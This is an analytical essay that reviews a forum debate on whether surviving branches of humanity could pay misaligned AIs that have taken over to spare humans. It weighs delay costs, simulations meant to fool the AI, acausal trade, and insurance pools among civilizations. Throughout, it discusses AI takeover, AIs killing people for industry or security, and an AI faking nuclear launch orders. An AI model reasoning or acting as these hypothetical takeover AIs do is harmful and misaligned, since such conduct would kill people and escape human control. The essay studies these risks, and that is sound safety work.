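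The expansion of space is accelerating, so galaxies keep moving out of reach. Something that leaves Earth today at the speed of light can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. If it leaves a year later, the limit is one light year closer. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks by 3/16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord gives the annual loss as about one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies. The proportion is much the same for slower ships, although they can reach fewer galaxies. These figures depend on the expansion continuing to accelerate, which Ord says is not settled.

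An AI that waits one second loses a small share of the power it could eventually have, but that share is about a trillion times as large as the share it would lose by never using the sunlight that falls on Earth.

The AI would lose more by delaying if alien civilizations were expanding towards Earth, because they would take territory it could have had. Matolcsi thinks the nearest ones are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, one would already have conquered Earth. He concludes that the AI loses at most one part in 100 million by delaying a year, but does not show how he gets this number.

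A rough calculation gives a somewhat higher figure than Matolcsi's. Suppose aliens surround Earth at a distance of 100 million light years, and they and the AI set out at the same time at nearly the speed of light. The AI meets them halfway, 50 million light years from Earth. If the AI starts a year late, it meets them half a light year closer to Earth, so it loses about 3 × 0.5/50 million of the volume it could have reached, or three parts in 100 million. Matolcsi's figure is therefore about the right size, but it is not a strict upper limit.

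The delay may be much shorter than a year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guessed in a forum comment that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down by closer to a month. He added that if AI develops as explosively as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the delay would be more like hours or days. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from September 2025, Greenblatt estimated that the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of its resources. On Ord's figures, a month's delay would lose the AI one part in 60 billion.

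In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI could speed itself up by burning the biosphere. He recalls, without having checked recently, that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If the AI were already collecting all of Earth's sunlight, burning the biosphere would put it ten days ahead, a gain worth about one part in 180 billion. Christiano calls this a rounding error compared with the delay from keeping Earth livable.

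Sparing people might not delay the AI at all. Matolcsi expects a sensible AI to spend a long time working out how to keep control of its probes before launching any, and it could build its factories on Mars in the meantime. Ord's figures support this expectation, since they imply that waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion.

One commenter warned against treating a tiny fraction as a tiny amount. A billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies, each with billions of stars. An AI that values resources linearly and is only slightly fond of people may well prefer the galaxies to sparing them. This is a bigger problem for anyone relying on the AI's kindness than for the survivors in worlds where alignment succeeded, who can also pay the AI in galaxies.

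### Eighty people's shares

To show that the survivors could compensate the AI for a year's delay, Matolcsi imagines that humanity succeeds in the next few years and divides the universe equally among the roughly 8 billion people now alive. A year's delay loses the AI one part in 100 million of the universe, so 80 people could make up the whole loss by giving up their shares.

The same sum gives very different answers for the other estimates:

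| What the AI gives up | Fraction of its universe | Equal shares needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ | Almost nothing |
| One month, no aliens | 1 in 60 billion | About an eighth of one share |
| One year, no aliens | 1 in 5 billion | 1.6 |
| One year, Matolcsi's figure with aliens | 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| One year, aliens on all sides | 3 in 100 million | 240 |

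These numbers are correct only if surviving and lost branches have equal measure, and they are just enough to make the AI indifferent. If surviving branches had a tenth of the measure and lost branches had nine tenths, 720 people would be needed instead of Matolcsi's 80. He says somewhat more than 80 would be needed, to account for unequal measure and to leave the AI a profit. He doesn't expect humanity to divide the universe exactly this way, but the example shows how few people would have to care.

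### Danger while control is insecure

A commenter on Matolcsi's post argued that these calculations left out most of what an AI would lose by leaving humans alive. The commenter said that an AI that cannot convert Earth has to start from a worse base, and that during each extra year someone could build a hostile AI or an asteroid could strike. Leaving people alive might lose the AI little once its victory was certain, but before then it could put everything at risk.

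A very small risk is enough to change the result. Suppose sparing people adds a one-in-a-million chance that an AI with linear returns loses everything. Its expected loss is a millionth of its universe, which on Ord's figures is as much as it would lose from 5,000 years of delay. The survivors pay exactly that much in Greenblatt's worked example, so this risk alone would use up the entire payment.

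The danger people would add therefore matters more than the delay they would cause the AI. Soares thinks it would be much easier to take people apart for materials than to watch them closely enough to stop them from building a competing superintelligence. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent guards for every person would need few resources compared with the people themselves.

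These replies are convincing for an AI that already has advanced technology and no rivals. They also fit Matolcsi's terms, which let the AI first stabilise the world and prevent anyone from building another AI.

The replies are weaker if several AIs are competing. Suppose two equally powerful AIs each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. It then has half as much industry as the other, so its share of the total falls from a half to a third, a loss of one sixth of everything. A lone AI that paused for a month would lose only one part in 60 billion.

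Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Greenblatt also thinks a race could make sparing people too great a sacrifice, if the AIs failed to agree to slow down together. Soares doesn't expect long struggles over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the dangerous period would be short and sparing people would require little sacrifice, but he is still more pessimistic than Christiano about human survival.

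An impatient AI would be a problem even if it had no rivals, because it would lose value by waiting. If it valued each year's results 1% less than the previous year's, it would lose about 1/1,200 of their value by waiting a month. Greenblatt says such AIs are possible, but thinks they would be less likely to take over and more willing to make deals with humans.

Killing people too soon can also be dangerous for the AI. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* concludes that if everyone in a society like today's suddenly died, the AI would probably doom itself too. People have to keep the power stations running until machines can do it. This gives an AI a reason to keep people alive without any payment, but only as long as it needs them.

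### Restraint during the takeover

Killing people may also help an AI to win. Greenblatt thinks deaths during a takeover could range from almost nobody to most of humanity. He expects a weaker AI to kill more people, because it would find it harder to secure its victory in other ways. An AI might also kill many people after the takeover if its hold on power was still incomplete. But it might want to keep some human allies for a while, which would be harder after a massacre.

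Other AIs may also try to take over and fail. Greenblatt points out that these attempts could kill many people, especially if there are many rogue AIs and one stands to gain from a pandemic. Christiano adds that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, then carry out its threats. One commenter worried most about nuclear weapons, which are deadlier to people than to machines. An AI with enough robots and factories to rebuild might start a nuclear war by breaking into computer systems or faking launch orders.

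The survivors cannot pay for much restraint at this stage. Suppose an AI with linear returns could avoid mass killing only by choosing a plan that was one percentage point less likely to succeed. At equal measure, the survivors would have to offer it more than 1% of their universe, which is 10,000 times the payment in Greenblatt's example. The offer could still prevent killing that doesn't improve the AI's chances, and it might change which of two almost equally good plans the AI chooses. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise places the remaining risk of extinction in the period before AIs have an overwhelming advantage.

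### Cheaper ways to keep people in existence

An AI that wanted the reward could look for a way to earn it that used fewer resources than leaving Earth intact. It might move people into a shelter, then boil the oceans and use the rest of the planet for industry. Or it might scan their brains and run them as software. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that keeping living people in a shelter would take even less. If the AI kept people only as software, he thinks it might take closer to a trillionth.

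If survivors offered the same reward for scans as for living people, the AI would scan everyone, because that costs it less. Matolcsi's price list avoids this by offering ten planets for people left alone on Earth and only two for conscious copies, so four fifths of the reward depends on leaving people physically alive. Suppose the full reward is one ten-millionth of the survivors' universe, which Matolcsi thinks enough people would readily contribute. At equal measure, four fifths of that is 80 times the billionth that Greenblatt gives as a probable ceiling on the cost of preserving Earth. The AI should then choose to preserve Earth, as long as doing so doesn't put its control at risk.

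Many people would not accept a scan as survival. If the AI destroys someone's body and starts a program with her memories, it is not obvious that she is still alive, even if the program is conscious and believes it is her. Matolcsi would pay for copies only if his superintelligent advisers assured him that the copies' experiences were like those of the original people. Even then, he says, the more morally conservative part of him wants people to stay physically alive.

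Greenblatt counts an upload as a death if the person would object to it on reflection, but not if she agreed to it or would be content with it. He also counts it as a death if the AI, without someone's informed consent, changes her so much that she becomes a very different person. An AI that rewired everyone's brain to approve of it would therefore count as having killed everyone, even though their bodies would still be alive.

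Storing people raises the same difficulty. One commenter thought that even an AI willing to spend a tiny fraction of its resources on people would quite likely kill hundreds of millions of them in a conflict, then round up most of the survivors and let them choose between being frozen and being killed. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would keep brain scans to sell to aliens, but he still describes the people it scans as dying. A parent whose children were in storage might be glad that they could live again one day, but would hardly say that the AI had left them alone.

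### The deaths a payment could prevent

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people now alive will die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls the subject very speculative, but his estimate is useful here because it separates the causes of death.

Industrial expansion is the cause of death that a payment could do most to prevent. Greenblatt estimates a 15% chance that it causes extinction and expects it to kill about 30% of people on average. These people would die because the AI wanted to build faster or didn't bother to protect them. By then, the AI might securely control the world and lose very little by sparing them.

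The payment would not necessarily save all of that 30%, because Greenblatt has already allowed for such trades. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small reason to keep people alive, which could come from its own values, from aliens or from surviving branches. He also thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small reason would not be enough, for example because the AIs are racing each other or a very clever AI never gets around to something so unimportant to it. A commenter on his post thought there was only about a 1% chance that trade with surviving branches would provide such a reason.

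Deaths during the takeover are much harder to prevent by payment. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. A payment might save people whose deaths would not help the AI take over, but probably not the others.

Some AIs may also want to harm people as an end in itself. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely and gives it an 8% chance of causing many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction. Humans feature heavily in training, which could leave an AI with strong preferences about them. Matolcsi accepts that no decent bargain may be possible with an AI that wants to do something terrible to the people in its own world.

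The offer requires an AI to weigh the payment against what it would give up by sparing humans, and an AI might also stop doing that. Another writer expects about 89% of people to die after a takeover, partly because a superintelligence might make a discovery in physics that overturned its picture of the world, and then set out to kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so. A payment would probably not protect anyone from that AI, however little it had to give up to spare them.

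## Whether surviving branches of humanity can afford the payment

The price of saving one Earth is what an AI gives up by sparing its people. Whether the survivors can pay depends on how many Earths they have to save. If surviving and lost branches have equal measure, each surviving branch has to save one, and eighty people's shares of the universe would roughly pay for a year's delay. If nearly every branch is lost, everything the survivors own might not be enough. Soares thinks something like the second case is likely if humanity fails here. He argued about it with Matolcsi and Greenblatt in the thread under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*.

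### Credence and measure

The offer depends on the actual share of branches in which humanity survives. That share can differ greatly from a person's credence, which is how confident she is that humanity will survive. If her credence is 20%, the actual share could still be almost anything.

Suppose two people both put humanity's chance of survival at 20%. The first thinks the outcome depends on accidents over the next few years and that one branch in five will survive. The second thinks it depends on facts about computer science that nobody knows yet. She gives a 20% chance that alignment is easy enough for this civilization, in which case almost every branch survives, and an 80% chance that it is far too hard, in which case only one branch in a billion does.

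There are four lost branches for every surviving one if the first person is right, and about a billion if the second person is right and alignment is hard. The AI in a lost branch is very probably in the hard case, because it has seen humanity fail.

Soares's view is close to the second person's. He guesses that success or failure is "grossly overdetermined", although nobody knows which. People are still unsure, for example, how far argument can sway the public and how sensibly governments would react if it did. He wouldn't be shocked if one outcome had vastly more measure than the other. That would only mean that a few chance events, such as seizures or a thunderstorm, could not have changed the result.

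Matolcsi understands the distinction but thinks the world is more chaotic than it suggests. He imagines a nuclear attack on Taiwan that halts chip development, while the president of El Salvador legalises designer-baby experiments after hearing a good pitch. Events like these could decide whether anyone solves alignment, and they don't depend on the facts of computer science.

The payment required also depends on when the AI makes its decision. An AI that follows the policy that looked best before anyone knew how hard alignment was would give the easy case its original 20% weight. The survivors would have to pay about four times what the AI gives up, the same as if one branch in five survived. An AI that decides after working out that alignment was hopeless would want about a billion times what it gives up.

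One commenter argued in favour of the offer that even if humans could never have solved alignment, an AI can't know that without evidence, such as how intelligent humans are. Matolcsi's terms require the AI to commit early, when it may not have this evidence. Another commenter replied that acausal trade usually takes place between superintelligences, which can take as long as they like to work things out. The difference between credence and measure is therefore a bigger problem for a trade with a mature AI than for an offer to a young one.

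### The price at three measures of survival

Rearranged, the acceptance condition says that the fraction the survivors pay must exceed the fraction the AI gives up, times the number of lost branches per surviving branch:

*f* > *c* × *L*/*S*.

The table applies this to two of the estimates of *c*. The larger, one part in 100 million, is Matolcsi's figure for a year's delay with alien civilizations nearby. The smaller, one part in 60 billion, is for a month's delay with no aliens.

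| Share of branches that survive | Lost branches per surviving branch | Payment if *c* is 1 in 100 million | Payment if *c* is 1 in 60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 60 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | About 1 in a million | About 1 in 600 million |
| 1 in a billion | About a billion | 10 whole universes | 1/60 of the universe |

Each column of the table uses a single price for saving one Earth. The larger estimate is a hundred-millionth of a universe, so a surviving branch that spent its whole universe could save 100 million Earths. If fewer than about one branch in 100 million survives, there are more than 100 million lost Earths for each surviving branch, and the survivors can't save them all.

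The amounts people have discussed would run out much sooner. Matolcsi expects people to contribute a ten-millionth of humanity's resources, which would save ten Earths. That covers all the lost branches only if at least one branch in eleven survives. Greenblatt's worked example uses one millionth, which would save a hundred Earths. If one branch in a hundred survives, this just covers the 99 lost branches and leaves the AI a profit of about 1%.

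One commenter assumed that if humanity ended up with 10% of the reachable universe across all branches, it could save at most 10% of the other Earths. Matolcsi replied that he wants to keep Earth much more than most AIs want to consume it, so he can offer ten distant planets for it. The commenter agreed that humanity could save many more than 10%. If humanity survived in one branch out of ten, each surviving branch would have nine other Earths to save. By Matolcsi's figure for delay, saving them would take slightly less than a ten-millionth of what that branch owns.

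Survivors who cannot afford every Earth could still pay for some. In the bottom row of the table, a surviving branch that gave up its whole universe could save a tenth of the lost Earths. If it paid only Greenblatt's millionth, it could save a hundred out of a billion. An AI might respond to such a small payment by tossing quantum coins and sparing people in only a tiny fraction of its branches, a possibility Soares raised when he discussed payments from other civilizations. Someone living in a lost branch would then have only a one in ten million chance of being spared.

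Matolcsi suggests several ways to make a low measure matter less. The survivors could simulate civilizations less prepared and worse coordinated than their own. An AI that took over such a world would have to consider that other versions of humanity were more competent and had probably succeeded. The survivors could also simulate Earths in much smaller universes, so that the AI would hope for a small share of a far larger one. Or they could interfere with the simulated AI's calculations, so that an AI in the real world could not trust its own conclusion that humans had been doomed.

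Greenblatt at first thought these ideas would only work on AIs with a poor decision theory. Matolcsi answered that rewarding AIs in less competent civilizations amounts to a bargain among civilizations that don't yet know how competent they are. Greenblatt accepted that this might make sense, but he still didn't think the trick with smaller universes would quite work, because the survivors would have to pay more to influence places with more measure.

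### Soares's threshold of 2⁻⁷⁵

The most extreme number in the debate comes from Soares's comment on his own essay. He supposed that humanity was 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success, which would give the surviving branches a measure of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²². If the value an AI places on matter is linear in the amount, he wrote, the survivors would struggle to buy a single star for humanity in the failed branches, even if they gave up all their matter.

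The arithmetic is roughly right. Ord estimates that at least 10²¹ stars are within reach. At 10²¹ stars, everything in a surviving universe would be worth about a fortieth of a star to an AI in the lost branches.

Matolcsi first read 2⁻⁷⁵ as an estimate of humanity's chances and replied that he did not believe it. Soares explained that he had chosen 75 because it is the point at which a whole universe can no longer buy one star, not as an estimate of how many branches survive. Separately, he guessed that if people die, the branches where those same people live have far less measure than 2⁻⁷⁵.

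The value of a star is also the wrong basis for the payment if the question is whether an AI will spare people. Under the larger estimate of delay, the survivors could not afford the payment after 27 coincidences. With a month's delay and no aliens, that limit rises to 36. If the AI lost only the sunlight that falls on Earth, they could still compensate it after 97. The disagreement about delay therefore changes the result as much as a large disagreement about humanity's luck.

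### Branches that split off early or late

Soares also asked who would be paying. If the survivors had to be the same people who died, living in a branch that split off just before the end, they would care a great deal about the victims, but hardly any of them would exist. Soares imagines people who can already hear an AI's self-replicating factories approaching. He thinks they would need an enormous number of lucky accidents to survive. As a very rough rule, he suggests counting each even-odds accident as one bit, in which case they would need about as many bits as it takes to specify a friendly AI, given what people already know.

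Survivors are easier to find in branches that split off earlier, because small accidents have had time to change more. A few decades are enough to change which people are born. Over longer periods, the course of history can change too, and Soares wonders how many accidents in the 1880s it would have taken to replace Hitler with a charismatic statesman who loved science. But survivors in branches that split off earlier also have more lost populations to consider, and they may prefer to save those most like themselves, such as versions of their own society that nearly survived.

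Matolcsi had taken Soares's phrase for the late branches, "last minute", to mean the last 60 seconds, and he agreed that little could change in that time. But he argued that if he starts from the present, most branches two years from now will contain someone with his memories and his ID card who will want to save the others. There will be many failed branches to save but also many branches with survivors, and he argued that only the ratio of the two matters.

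The acceptance condition supports him on this point. Going further back adds both payers and people to pay for, and the price depends on the ratio between them. Matolcsi considers a case in which humanity's chance is 2⁻⁷⁵ from today but was one in a million 40 years ago, and asks whether he should then simply plead with people over 40 to promise to pay. By the larger estimate of delay, survivors of the earlier split would need to give up 1% of their universe, which is 10,000 times the payment in Greenblatt's example, but they could afford it.

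People in surviving branches would also have to care about people whose lives separated from theirs long ago. Greenblatt expects many to, because anyone over 50 is alive on both sides of a split 35 years ago and may care about other versions of themselves and their children. He thinks they would probably value these people at least a tenth as much as people from a very recent split. Soares thinks people quickly stop identifying with their counterparts. He once watched a friend toss a quantum coin to decide who got a treat, lose, and mourn that someone else would get to eat it.

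Matolcsi believes that if the payers are close counterparts of people alive today, people today partly save themselves, since both groups are likely to make the same decision about paying. Soares compared this to a child who sees a firefighter rescue someone and says he would do the same if he were big and strong, though the child deserves almost none of the credit. Matolcsi accepts the comparison for a far more competent civilization that split off long ago, but not for genetic copies of people alive now.

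Soares doubts that, if this civilization fails, even 1% of all human branches since about 12,000 years ago succeed, because he thinks its failure is connected to the whole of recorded history. He guesses that finding survivors would mean going back at least a generation and relying on changes in the weather to produce an unusually capable population. He concludes that the successful branches could not pay for everyone.

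Soares's doubt about 1% is not enough to support that conclusion. At 1%, the survivors need only about a millionth of their universe, and at one in 10,000 they need about a ten-thousandth. Even by the larger estimate of delay, they run out of resources only if the ratio is below one in 100 million. Soares may well believe it is that low, but he does not calculate how fast survival becomes more common as the split moves back.

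### Whether such small odds leave room for safety work

Matolcsi and Greenblatt also argued that Soares could not believe in such small odds and still think it worthwhile to work on AI safety. Quantum accidents affect which child is conceived, so Soares's existence depends on them. If all the quantum accidents of the past 50 years together could change humanity's chance of success by at most 2⁻⁷⁵, then his life's work could not change it by more than that. Matolcsi thought Soares would in that case do more good by buying malaria bednets.

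Greenblatt calculated this using Soares as an example. He guessed that Soares was 35 and supposed that the chance of an AI takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed, because Soares might be expected to do something else if he thought his effect was much smaller. One bit of quantum randomness 35 years ago was enough to decide whether Soares existed, and a similar bit could have produced someone else as useful. A single bit can therefore lower the risk by at least one in 10 billion, vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵, and 75 well-chosen bits should lower it further.

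The same reasoning works over ten years. Ten bits might be enough to change the weather, or which children are born, so that Soares avoids an illness and works for one extra week. That week would be about a thousandth of a 20-year career and would lower the risk by about one in 10 trillion. Greenblatt was sure there were more efficient ways to use the bits.

Matolcsi made a similar argument about a single year. He finds it hard to put the yearly chance that a person as important to the field as Soares dies, falls seriously ill or loses his career to a scandal below 0.1%. People also lose weeks or months of work to smaller accidents. So after a year, the luckier branches contain slightly more good safety work than the typical one. If that difference barely affects humanity's chances, then a year of Soares's work barely affects them either.

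One commenter replied that people vote even though a single vote rarely decides an election, and that someone could work on alignment for similar reasons. Soares asked whether Matolcsi would give up on a deterministic universe just because its fate was already fixed, even though he didn't know what it was.

Soares agreed that earlier accidents have far more influence. He thought it very likely that 75 coincidences starting 50 years ago would be enough to save humanity, because they could change so much of the population. If the coincidences started in 2024 and Earth really was doomed, his best guess was that it would take more than 75. He had not thought about this in detail and was open to argument. He had meant his most pessimistic remarks to apply to people who could already hear the factories coming.

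He also said that his work is worth doing because of the worlds where his choices can change the outcome. This is a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, because someone can work hard on the modest chance that the outcome is still open while believing that, if it isn't, almost no branch survives. Greenblatt acknowledged a similar difficulty in his own calculation. He had averaged over worlds where Soares's work helps a lot and worlds where it hardly helps, but the trade depends on what happens across the quantum branches of one world.

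Even if the calculation is right, surviving branches may not be able to afford the offer. Greenblatt noted that a survival rate of around one in 10 billion would make a trade difficult. At that rate, each surviving branch would have to pay 100 universes under the larger estimate of delay, or a sixth of a universe if *c* is only one part in 60 billion. Matolcsi likewise allowed that if the true rate were one in a billion, safety work could still be worthwhile, but paying an AI for a year's delay would be hard.

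### More goals than anyone could pay for

A different objection applies even if half of all branches survive. One commenter supposed that it takes 100 bits to describe which misaligned AI a civilization has built, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁰. Giving ten planets to each would take about 10³¹ planets, and there may be only about 10²¹ stars within reach. If the survivors simulated as many of these AIs as they had enough planets for, they would cover such a small share of the possibilities that an AI could ignore the simulations and take the planet it is on.

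Dividing the payment in proportion to how common each goal is solves the problem in principle, but there are so many goals that each would receive a tiny fraction of a star. Matolcsi instead proposes that the survivors in each branch "spin a big quantum wheel" to pick one possible AI at random, then pay that AI in full if it would have spared people. Different surviving branches pick different AIs, so no single branch has to pay every AI.

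If an AI controls a given share of the lost branches, the wheel picks it in the same share of the surviving ones. The number of possible AIs therefore cancels out, as it did with a hundred goals, leaving only the original ratio and the size of the payment.

Matolcsi thought this required the branches to actually exist. If there is only one world, he would go back to simulations, which mainly require the AI to believe that humans are probably simulating it. Greenblatt thought the argument should also work with one world and no simulations, provided the AI follows something like UDT and starts from reasonable probabilities. The AI would then weigh a small chance of payment in a world that might have existed against what it gives up in its own world.

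### Real civilizations and plausible ones

The wheel works as described only if the survivors give each AI roughly the right chance. Soares argued that they could not do this, because they could not tell which civilizations really fell and which only could have fallen.

He considered a case in which a much more competent version of humanity survives in one branch in a billion, and humanity dies in the rest. It seems the survivors could toss 30 quantum coins to choose one of the billion lost civilizations and spend a millionth of their universe on saving it. Weighted by measure, each lost civilization would get about 10⁻¹⁵ of a universe, or roughly a million stars. This would easily compensate the AI for Earth's matter and sunlight, but not for a year's delay.

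But the survivors have no list of the billion civilizations. They have to work out from physics and their own history what else might have happened, and Soares expected nearly all the civilizations they came up with to have almost no measure. He compared the real ones to thin, wiggly curves etched all over a disc. It is easy to draw a plausible curve through a random point on the disc, but much harder to pick only points on the real curves.

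As another example, suppose someone squeezes the gas in a box into one corner, then releases it and waits until it fills the box. An observer who then measures its pressure and temperature can describe many arrangements of molecules that match those measurements. If time ran backwards, the real arrangement would return to the corner, but almost none of the observer's guesses would. To find one that did, the observer would have to simulate the gas more or less from the moment of its release. By analogy, the survivors might have to simulate the universe from the Big Bang.

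Soares stated the problem in terms of entropy, which here measures uncertainty in bits. If the survivors have *k* more bits of uncertainty than there are in the real set of branches, only about one in 2ᵏ of the civilizations they consider is real. The rest of their payment goes to AIs that took over nowhere. The acceptance condition becomes

*S* × *f* × 2⁻ᵏ > *L* × *c*.

In Greenblatt's example, where the survivors pay a hundred times what the AI gives up, seven extra bits would be enough to ruin the trade. Soares guessed that distant survivors who spent the resources of whole stars on the problem would still have 50 or more extra bits left. If, in addition, only one branch in a billion survived, they could not buy a single star. Soares thought 1,000 extra bits was a very reasonable guess, in which case they could buy practically nothing.

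One commenter thought that such mistakes would cancel out, and compared them to trying to resurrect a particular person by generating a random file. The file almost always encodes someone else, but people in other branches are trying to resurrect other people, and some of them will produce the right person by accident. Likewise, survivors who model the wrong AI have correctly modelled one from another branch. This works if the wrong guesses are spread over AIs that exist, but Soares worried that nearly all of them would match nothing real.

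Matolcsi's main reply was that the AI is just as ignorant as the survivors about which civilizations are real, so it can't use their mistakes to tell where it is. Another commenter disagreed, using a Solomonoff inductor, an idealized reasoner that considers every program that could produce its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. The commenter argued that a program for a simulated world has to be longer, because it must first produce a universe with a spacefaring civilization and then locate one simulation inside it.

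Matolcsi thought the two programs would be about the same length, since one has to specify a branch, the Earth, and a time and place on it, and the other a branch, the planet with the computer, and a time and place in the simulation. Soares answered that this would be true if the survivors had only one simulation they could run. Since they are choosing from an enormous number, the second program needs extra bits to specify which one they chose.

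### What Soares withdrew

Soares changed his mind while he and Matolcsi were agreeing on the terms of their bet, and gave two reasons. The first was that the simulation the survivors end up running is in a real branch with substantial measure, however many possibilities they considered, so their uncertainty is not the uncertainty that matters. They could even avoid guessing by finding life that has evolved in their own territory and waiting until it is about to launch a misaligned AI. Such life might not exist, and hiding from it might take a lot of resources, but Soares accepted that the mere possibility was enough for Matolcsi's argument.

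The second reason applies even if the survivors guess badly. As long as no AI can tell whether it is simulated, misaligned AIs as a whole control more of reality if they all accept than if they all refuse. Soares called his claim that simulators must concentrate on sufficiently real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect".

This removes the factor 2⁻ᵏ from the condition but leaves *S* and *L* unchanged. Soares did not withdraw his view that survivors are rare in the cases where humanity dies, and he still thought the arrangement amounts to an AI selling its creators to aliens in its own universe.

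A commenter thought he had given up too much. If the survivors choose from a vast range of imagined histories, they never run most of the possible simulations. An ideal reasoner would account for this. It would also have expected many simulations to contain visible flaws, and would notice that its own world had none. If no survivors anywhere happened to simulate its exact world, it could correctly conclude that its world was real. The commenter admitted that this depends on the reasoner being able to distinguish a very good simulation from a perfect one, and that it was unclear how far the argument applies to minds with limited computing power.

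Soares agreed that even a superintelligence would find it hard in practice to fool another one, because of entropy. If the survivors can't fool the AI, he said, their purchasing power falls dramatically, except when they deal with an AI built by life in their own universe. He thought this hardly mattered, because they could still deal with those AIs. The objection is also weaker against Matolcsi's original plan, in which the AI has to commit itself early, before it can reason anything like an ideal Solomonoff inductor.

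## Pooling the risk with other civilizations

If humanity's surviving branches have too few resources to pay for the lost ones, other species might pay instead. Greenblatt suggested this in the thread under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He supposed that naturally evolved life, on Earth or elsewhere, keeps control of 1% of reality by measure and would spend a millionth of its resources on stopping AIs from killing their makers. He meant the 1% to be conservative, and elsewhere in the thread he guessed that the share was about half.

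A millionth of 1% is one part in 100 million of everything. This is just enough to cover Matolcsi's figure for a year's delay with aliens nearby. The same is true if humanity survives in one branch out of a hundred, but here none of the payers has to be human.

Soares was willing to grant the 1% but doubted the millionth. He expected species to spend their resources on their own kind and saw no reason in decision theory for them to rescue foolish, doomed strangers. Greenblatt conceded that he had applied an argument for rescuing one's own civilization too broadly. He then gave a different argument, in which species pay for one another's rescue because none of them knows beforehand which will need it.

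### The three-planet example

Greenblatt imagines three inhabited planets with equal measure. Each species thinks it has a 50% chance of losing control to an AI, and the three risks are independent. Each would give as much as a thousandth of its future resources to avoid dying. They agree that any planet that aligns its AI will pay misaligned AIs on the other planets to spare their makers.

| Planets that align their AI | Chance | Result |
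|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | Nobody needs rescuing |
| 2 | 3/8 | Two winners pay for one loser |
| 1 | 3/8 | One winner pays for two losers |
| 0 | 1/8 | Everyone dies |

The agreement raises each species' chance of survival from 1/2 to 7/8, because a species dies only if all three planets fail. In exchange, it accepts a 3/8 chance of having to pay. Even if only one species succeeded, it could pay both AIs enough. If it split a thousandth of its territory between them, and their territories were as large as its own, each would get about 50,000 times what Matolcsi estimates it would lose from a year's delay.

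The agreement does not make alignment any more likely to succeed. Each species still has only a 1/2 chance of controlling its own future, and the extra 3/8 is the chance of living on one planet in a universe that belongs to an AI.

A species that fails at alignment gets help only if it would have paid to help others had it succeeded. Without this rule, every species would do best to accept rescue and never pay. But the rule requires the successful species to work out what a failed one would have done in their position.

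Greenblatt put all three planets in one universe to keep the example simple. The winners can eventually meet the AIs and pay them directly, so nobody has to trade across branches. The AIs still have to foresee the payment when they decide whether to kill anyone.

### When everyone fails together

Insurance works badly when all the policyholders suffer the same disaster. Suppose that half the time the three planets share one fate, so that all succeed or all fail with equal probability, and that otherwise their risks are independent. Each species then survives with probability

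1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 7/8 = 11/16.

That is still better than 1/2, but the agreement now adds only half as much as before. Recruiting more planets would not help much either. With ten planets, a species would have a 99.9% chance if the risks were independent, but just under 75% if the planets shared one fate half the time. Adding more planets could not raise the second figure above 75%, because all of them would fail together a quarter of the time.

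The civilizations in the pool could plausibly all fail at alignment, because the same facts of computer science hold everywhere. If aligning an AI is too hard for any species at roughly humanity's level, no species in a pool of such species will succeed and be able to compensate the misaligned AIs. Soares thinks there is a decent chance of this. He mentions worlds where dath ilan, a much more capable civilization in Yudkowsky's fiction, could handle alignment but Earth could not come close. In those worlds, he says, pooling with aliens who look as doomed as humanity is not much better than pooling with every branch of human history from the past 12,000 years.

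One forum writer has suggested that civilizations could make their failures less correlated by choosing their strategies at random. Suppose three planets each have two ways to handle AI, only one of which works, and nobody can tell which. If all three choose the same one, there is an even chance that they all die. If each tosses its own coin, there is a 7/8 chance that at least one chooses correctly and can pay the misaligned AIs on the others. The writer proposed, for example, a 5% chance of following Yudkowsky and Soares's advice with less arguing. The drawback is that when one strategy looks better than the other, some planets have to choose the one that looks worse.

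### The smoker who wants cancer insurance

Soares accepted that the three species would make the deal if they had no other options, but he thought it would fail once the competent ones could estimate their own risks better. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker who already has a grapefruit-sized tumour in his throat, where smoking stands for incompetence and the tumour for approaching death by AI. People would not share a cancer insurance pool with him. He could say that they would all have joined before they knew who was ill, and that they should honour that now. The others could answer that they don't smoke. He might still get donations, but as charity rather than insurance.

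Greenblatt replied that the smoker should have joined at ten, before he started smoking. Greenblatt imagined a selfish society where everyone has a one in ten chance of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy. A ten-year-old could get very good health insurance, in case she stays poor, by promising a millionth of her fortune if she becomes rich. Many people would take this deal, and the insurers would make a lot of money. He thinks people rarely insure their whole income like this because they are irrational, there are legal obstacles, and bad risks tend to sign up first.

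He also showed what the species would lose by waiting. Suppose each can find out, by thinking for a while, whether its risk is 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. If they think first, the safe ones no longer need insurance and the doomed ones can insure only each other. Judged before anyone starts thinking, each species' chance of survival is then back to about 1/2, compared with 7/8 if they all join first. So every species would prefer that they all join before thinking.

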